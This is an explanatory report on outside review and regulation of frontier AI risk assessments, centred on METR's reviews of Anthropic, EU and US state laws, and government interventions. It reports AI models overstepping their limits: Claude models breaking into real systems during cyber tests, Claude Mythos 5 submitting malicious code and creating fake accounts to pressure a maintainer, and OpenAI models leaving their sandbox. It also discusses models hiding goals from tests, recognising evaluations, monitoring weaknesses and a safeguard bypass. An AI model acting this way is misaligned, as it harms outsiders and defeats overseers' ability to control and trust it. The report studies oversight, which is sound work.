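| November 2026 | Automated research by the same models | The private report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

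### The pilot report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a practice report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's released models "very low, but not fully negligible".

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, its own internal review and samples of its test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but completed only one interview before publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

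One of Anthropic's answers, that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, turned out to be doubtful. Such pressure can make this written reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. METR's request for details led Anthropic to look again. The company found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, which a fine would not have prevented.

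METR initially had six significant and 17 minor objections to Anthropic's report. After Anthropic revised it, three significant and nine minor objections remained. METR concluded that the evidence as a whole supported the report's verdict. It was still unsure, mainly about how much the model could reason about bad behaviour without revealing that reasoning, and whether the model had recognised Anthropic's tests as tests. GPT-6 Astra later seemed to recognise some of OpenAI's tests.

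### Sixteen employees and a box marked "unlikely"

METR's doubts grew with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it marked itself "uncertain" about one of the four claims supporting the argument, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected they could have missed other things too.

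It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed where its limits were. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the survey's result as none of the 16 believing the model could do this.

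METR examined the survey more closely in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That section concerned the danger that a model could take over research, above all research on AI itself, and set off progress too fast to control. METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% had to tick the same box.
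- The form told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- One of those five people never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the reply as a "no".

Following up only with those who gave worrying answers could have biased the result even if nobody felt pressured. If four of the 16 had misread the question, two in each direction, the company would have corrected the two false alarms and left the two false reassurances in place. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

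METR objected more broadly to Anthropic's reasoning that a model unable to fully automate AI research posed little risk of this kind. It replied that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research.

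### Right answers from weak evidence

Suppose a company writes ten risk reports, and the true risk is low in nine cases. An assessor who writes "low" every time without investigating will be right nine times. A reviewer who checks only the conclusions will agree nine times, and may come to trust an assessor who would never notice the one case where the risk isn't low.

METR checks both Anthropic's conclusion and the evidence for it, but only the conclusion affects what Anthropic may do. Once Anthropic's two officers have decided that the risk is acceptable, no rule requires them to reconsider if a reviewer finds the argument unconvincing. A notified body can refuse to certify an insulin pump because the test results don't support the manufacturer's claims, even if the pump is probably safe. Britain's chemical plant inspectors likewise decided whether the operator had made its case. Under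 either arrangement, Anthropic would have failed on the findings of METR's May review, but it was free to carry on as before.

Another problem is that the evidence from months of public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer reads the company's file before release and estimates a 10% chance that the model can automate research, and that such an ability would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed by the public for three months. If three months pass without a report, the reviewer's estimate falls to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). The reviewer can now agree that the risk is low, but the company had to decide when the estimate was 10%. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 might therefore have been less favourable if it had written them before the release.

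A model kept inside the company doesn't get this kind of public testing. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in August 2026 and has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can overlook incidents in its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet.

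Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Preparing the files was enough to bring the incident to light, without METR having to read anything. Neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account when they assessed that model in the spring. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

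### Less access, then more

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on its models up to 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part on misalignment for METR in October, and they call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw nothing beyond the internal version of the report.

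Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the company's safeguards and training. That reason will weaken as models improve, so it may not hold for the next model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

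They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had. Someone who read only the public report would probably have overrated the monitoring.

Anthropic discloses some of these weaknesses, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Its report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an outside review.

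METR had far better access for its next review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

Anthropic kept the right to block publication of the March, May and October reviews entirely. Such a veto can distort the public record, because readers never see the reviews a company suppresses. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had failed to appear. It also let METR publish the sharp criticism in May and October, which suggests it wasn't using the veto to protect its reputation.

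On 5 November, METR published two documents based on high-level access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because crossing such a threshold helps determine whether Anthropic must seek an external review. Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, but there is no public evidence that METR's review changed its mind.

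Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a fair concern given the report's subject. METR had seen little evidence in October and a great deal in November, but in November it could no longer publish everything it wrote, so the public had to take much of its assessment on trust.

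### What Anthropic changed

The reviews mostly made Anthropic's reports more accurate without changing the residual risk. METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections after Anthropic revised the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In May, METR expected the company to correct its account of the employee who hadn't answered the survey question. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the later edits to its pilot report focused on "clarifying the situation as it existed rather than introducing new safeguards".

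In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company did so because it was less certain overall about how its models behave in cybersecurity settings. The change fits METR's criticism, which it had been making since 2025, that Anthropic was too confident in its tests of behaviour. But Anthropic didn't attribute the change to METR, and the break-ins during cybersecurity tests would be enough to explain it.

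Neither rating is defined by a number, so "low" could mean twice as much risk as "very low" or 50 times as much. For automated research, it isn't clear whether the rating changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes it as staying at "low" with less conviction. But METR's May review quotes Anthropic calling the risk "low" in one passage and gives the company's overall conclusion as "very low".

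A third revision concerned something METR had not reviewed. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that these filters were not running on about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic did not know this when it issued its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons, and it later changed the verdict to a less favorable one.

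METR might not have caught the gap even if it had read those sections. A reviewer can judge from a written description whether a filter would be good enough, but has to test the live system to learn whether it is switched on. Similarly, the paperwork for PIP's breast implants described one gel while the factory used another.

There is no public evidence that any of the five reviews delayed or altered a release, and they had little chance to. METR published its pilot review about five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. By the time of the May review, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The October review appeared 97 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered.

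Anthropic has held models back for other reasons, as in its November pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Dario Amodei defends the company's record of costly safety measures and lists the delay of its Mythos model as one of them. He does not connect the delay to an outside review in that list.

### Checks at other companies

The weaknesses in Anthropic's risk assessments are unusually well documented because Anthropic let METR look for them. Assessments at companies that have published less may have weaknesses that are as bad or worse, and a company with worse assessments has more reason to refuse outside review.

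For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating without permission. METR wrote the assessment, so the companies were not grading their own work, though they took part voluntarily. In October 2026, METR announced that a trial stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI counts monitoring among its safeguards when it judges residual risk, so the test bears directly on that judgment.

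More often, outsiders test a model for one kind of danger and the developer reports the results in the model's system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports tests by five organisations. These testers can discover that a model is better at hacking than its developer thought. They usually can't say whether the overall risk is acceptable, because that also depends on safeguards and internal evidence that they haven't seen.

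Government institutes can publish findings that are unwelcome to a developer. On 4 August 2026, ten days before Anthropic's Risk Report came out, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a hacking test. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm had resulted.

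The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so the result of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is better evidence of inherent risk and doesn't measure the residual risk of the product Anthropic sells. The institute had also left internet access on, so the test itself put outsiders at risk. That was its usual practice in such tests, but it has since stopped. In October, the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident, giving readers a rare chance to compare a developer's account with someone else's.

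The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades the companies' written policies. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

The French non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic scored highest. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which SaferAI weights heavily, though another grader might not.

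Both sets of grades were given before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and Google rewrote its own in April. They are useful for comparing companies, including those that have never given METR inside access, because anyone can read a published framework. But the graders rely mainly on what companies disclose, so Anthropic would have received the same credit for promising bioweapon filters during the eleven months when some of those filters were off.

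## What do AI laws require beyond the developer's own judgement?

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic allowed it to. The European Union and California now require the largest AI developers by law to disclose parts of their risk assessments, and a New York law is due to do the same from January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. In June 2026 the US government forced a released model off the market anyway, apparently using its export powers.

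### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems built for a particular use and for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as choosing between job applicants, or is part of a product that already needs outside certification. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

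Under Article 9(5), the provider's safeguards must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until it is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement or set an acceptance criterion, but it ranks the safeguards in much the same order as ISO/IEC.

The judge's identity depends on Article 43, which sets out the checks before sale:

| Kind of high-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
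|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and justice | The provider alone ("internal control") |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if it hasn't, or if no such standards exist | A notified body, or a public authority if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum service |
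| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever checks the product under its own law, usually a notified body |

Under internal control, the provider examines its own technical file, confirms that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity. The drowsiness cameras from the bus company example would probably fall in the first row, because employers would use them to monitor staff. The software's maker would then decide whether 40 or 120 wrongful suspensions a year was acceptable, and no outsider would read its reasoning before the cameras went on sale.

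A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document why. National authorities can later demand the file, reject that conclusion, or order an unsafe system off the market. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

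None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most systems in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

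The Commission had first proposed making the delay depend on whether technical standards and certification bodies were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The standards also affect who checks the systems. If the biometric standards are still missing in December 2027, makers of biometric systems will need an outside check, but many of them won't need one once the standards exist.

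### The Code of Practice for the largest models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and a model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

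Most of the relevant developers have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts, requires each signatory to write a safety framework that describes and justifies its own criteria for accepting risk. The company must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

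Commitment 4 of the code covers how a company decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, or uses other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. It then compares the model with those criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might weaken. The company may proceed if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

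This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which can allow a release even when the industry's total risk is high. But each signatory still writes its own definition of "acceptable", and the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. A signatory could include marginal risk in its criteria, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that was justified.

Before release, the company writes a model report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and which foreseeable changes would undermine the argument. The company must also describe how it reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. OpenAI's compliance document for the EU adopts the requirement to identify changes that would undermine the argument.

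The AI Office usually receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. If a company released a model on Monday 7 September, the full report could arrive on Monday 28 September, after three weeks of public use. By contrast, the GDPR requires prior consultation to happen before the processing starts.

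### Two ways to skip the outside evaluator

With two exemptions, the code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. This goes further than OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, which leave outside advice optional.

The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk has already been judged acceptable. The company must know the reference model well, find no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, and show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This makes sense for a slightly cheaper version of last spring's model, because repeating every biological test on it would waste scarce experts' time.

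But the company makes that comparison itself, and a weak test makes two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the old model solves 38 of 100 hacking problems. The new one also solves 38 when the company tests it with simple tools, but would solve 70 with a debugger and several attempts. The company could use the lower score to justify skipping the evaluator, who might have tried the debugger.

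The second exemption is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model for bioweapon risk and also keep its details secure, so a real shortage is plausible. But a company could also create a shortage by offering only a few days of access when many evaluators are on holiday. A company that uses either exemption must explain why to the AI Office, which would then have a record of even a weak justification.

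Even without an exemption, the code requires external review but not external sign-off. The company considers the evaluator's findings and then decides whether to release, and the evaluator can't stop it.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to overrule a company's decision after it is made. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep the formal powers in reserve.

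The AI Office began using those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

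After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A Commission spokesman said at a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. None of these accounts describes a fine, an order to add safeguards or a recall.

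Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act on a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duty to mitigate risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Both could be right, because a company can have a duty before release that the AI Office has no clear way to enforce until afterwards. This gap matters because the break-ins happened during tests.

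The AI Office also relies on companies to report their own accidents. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged the omission.

When the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Thirty-six people spread over 30 developers would be about one each. They could read the model reports but could hardly repeat many of the tests behind them.

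### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. The act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

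Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition sets no limit on probability.

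The developer must also state how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. It doesn't have to use any outside evaluators. Unless its framework promised outside assessment, a statement that no outside organisation assessed the model would meet the requirement.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
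|---|---|---|---|
| What must the public see? | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and a summary of each risk assessment, with some redactions | Much the same as in California |
| What does an authority receive? | The full framework and model report | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports, to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
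| Must an outsider assess the model? | Yes, with two exemptions | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | No, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders |
| How fast must a developer report an incident? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
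| Can an authority stop a release because of its risk? | Not by withholding approval, but the AI Office can have a model restricted or recalled | No | No |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could then have decided whether a developer's residual risk was unreasonable, whatever the developer's own framework allowed. The amended law omits that prohibition.

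Congress could also weaken both states' laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners to help them defend computer systems. Anthropic had judged Fable's remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market.

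Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

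The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Media reports attributed it to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China when it suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. Applying one to every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

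Anthropic is the source of what is known about the evidence, and it had an interest in playing that evidence down. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

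If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, so the marginal risk was close to zero. The government may still have had reason to worry, because only the safeguards separated Fable from the abilities of Mythos, and one small flaw could be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a way to bypass them broadly. Outsiders can't weigh the two arguments because the government never published its own.

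Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a looser standard than any in Anthropic's policy.

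The intervention did change a safeguard, which METR's reviews rarely did. But the 99% figure applies only to the one technique in Amazon's report, and the new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic objected mainly to the process. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory procedure, and that this order had not followed one.

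### The staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that Sol did not cross the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still limited the release because the government asked it to. About 20 companies got access at first, with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

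CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source described the outcome as a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Neither side has published evidence that the tests found a problem or that OpenAI changed anything as a result.

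The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This is narrower than a ban because it leaves in place any powers the government has under other laws, and the order against Fable came ten days later.

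OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, since the government had just shown that it could take a rival's model off the market within hours. OpenAI said cooperating was the best path to a wider release, but objected to such a process becoming the norm. In practice, someone outside the company influenced the timing of the release without having to identify a legal power, state an acceptance criterion or take responsibility for the remaining risk.

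The voluntary scheme may not make this much clearer. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only participating companies will know its contents.

### Enforceable promises, self-set standards

Supporters of disclosure laws can point out that developers used to face no penalty for breaking a voluntary policy. In California, the attorney general can now seek a penalty in court against a large developer that ignores its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger. Publishing a standard lets customers, journalists and rival companies check it. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

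The drawback is that the state measures each company against its own promises. For example, two companies might release equally dangerous models, each with safeguards that fail against 4% of attacks. In its framework, Company A promised an outside test of every model and a failure rate below 1%. Company B promised only "appropriate" testing and "adequate" safeguards. If neither commissions an outside test, A has broken the law twice, while B may not have broken it at all. This gives A a reason to make its promises weaker or vaguer when it next revises its framework.

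An over-optimistic grade is also hard to punish, because SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's employees who ticked "unlikely" would face little risk of a penalty. The exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework itself, so a developer that promised a filter and forgot to switch it on could still be liable.

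California's penalty would also do little to deter developers from deliberately understating risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that declaring high residual risk would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. A developer that understated the risk would be $49 million better off after a single $1 million penalty, even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover is €1.2 billion. If the delay cost €50 million, understating the risk would lose money on average once the chance of being fined that maximum exceeded about 4%.

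The criticism that regulators only check whether companies kept their own promises applies most strongly to the two American states. In the EU, Article 55 imposes a duty to mitigate systemic risk regardless of a company's own framework, and the code requires that framework to be "state-of-the-art". The AI Office could therefore tell company B that "adequate" is not an acceptance criterion, or tell company A that 1% is too high. However, it would make that judgement after release, when the company knows far more about the model than it does, and it has not yet publicly made one.

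## Could someone other than the developer give the final approval?

In other industries, someone other than the developer already gives the final approval. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred companies from operating an offshore platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted their safety case. No law gives an outsider that power over general-purpose AI models. Researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed several arrangements that come close to it. They differ most in what happens when the outsider refuses approval.

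### Licences, safety cases and private verifiers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in *Safe before sale* that regulators oversee the most capable models much as the FDA oversees medicines and devices. The developer would have to convince a public agency, and could not take a difficult application to a competing reviewer.

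The comparison with the FDA is weaker on evidence. Researchers can count how many patients die in a heart valve trial, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. An agency that approves AI models would have to decide from indirect evidence, such as tests of what a model can do and attempts to break its safeguards.

Safety cases suit that situation better, because the regulator judges the developer's argument and doesn't need to set the tests in advance. But the developer chooses what to include in the case, so the regulator has to notice what is missing. Boeing's simulator check of MCAS, for example, looked adequate to anyone who didn't ask about the failed sensor.

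A third approach gives the job to private firms licensed by the government. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and revoke the licences of regulators that do the job badly. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 made the arrangement voluntary. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies, each with its own plan for judging risk, and a developer certified by one of them would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

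If several bodies compete for developers' business, the most lenient one may attract the most. Reporters exploited the same weakness in Europe's notified bodies when they sought approval for an imaginary hip replacement. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient body's designation, but would first have to find out that it was lenient.

AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential evidence. In January 2026 it proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers can see from the level how thorough the audit was, which they couldn't learn from a plain "pass".

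Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. It asks countries to agree on common standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering them. It suggests that, until governments act, auditors and standards bodies could enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. It doesn't specify who would choose or pay the third parties, or whether a developer whose argument failed would have to stop.

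| | Who sets the acceptance criterion? | Who appoints and pays the assessor? | What can the assessor see? | What triggers the assessment? | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or licence | Legislators or the agency | The state, often with fees from applicants | Whatever the law requires | A size or capability set in law | Yes |
| Safety case judged by a regulator | The regulator sets the goal, and the developer argues that it has met it | The state, often with fees from operators | The full case, plus inspections | A legal definition of who needs one | Yes, if the law requires acceptance |
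| SB 813, early version | The private body, in a plan the state has reviewed | The state designates the bodies, and the developer picks one | What the body's plan requires | The developer applies | No, but it can refuse a certificate |
| AVERI's graded audits | Outside standards and the developer's own claims | Normally the developer | Confidential evidence, more at higher levels | The developer agrees, unless a law or customer insists | Not by itself |
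| Anthropic's recommendation | Third parties judge what is adequate | Left open | Left open | Third parties decide who must submit | Left open |

Only the first two proposals clearly amount to external sign-off. A private certificate could become nearly as powerful if insurers or large customers refused to deal with developers that lacked one. A public regulator can also divide a tolerable total risk among several developers, which a verifier that works for one developer at a time can't do.

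Anthropic's chief executive now asks for legislation too. He warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His principles include testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Congress has passed little AI legislation so far, but Stanton thinks that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

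### Who certifies that a model has crossed a threshold?

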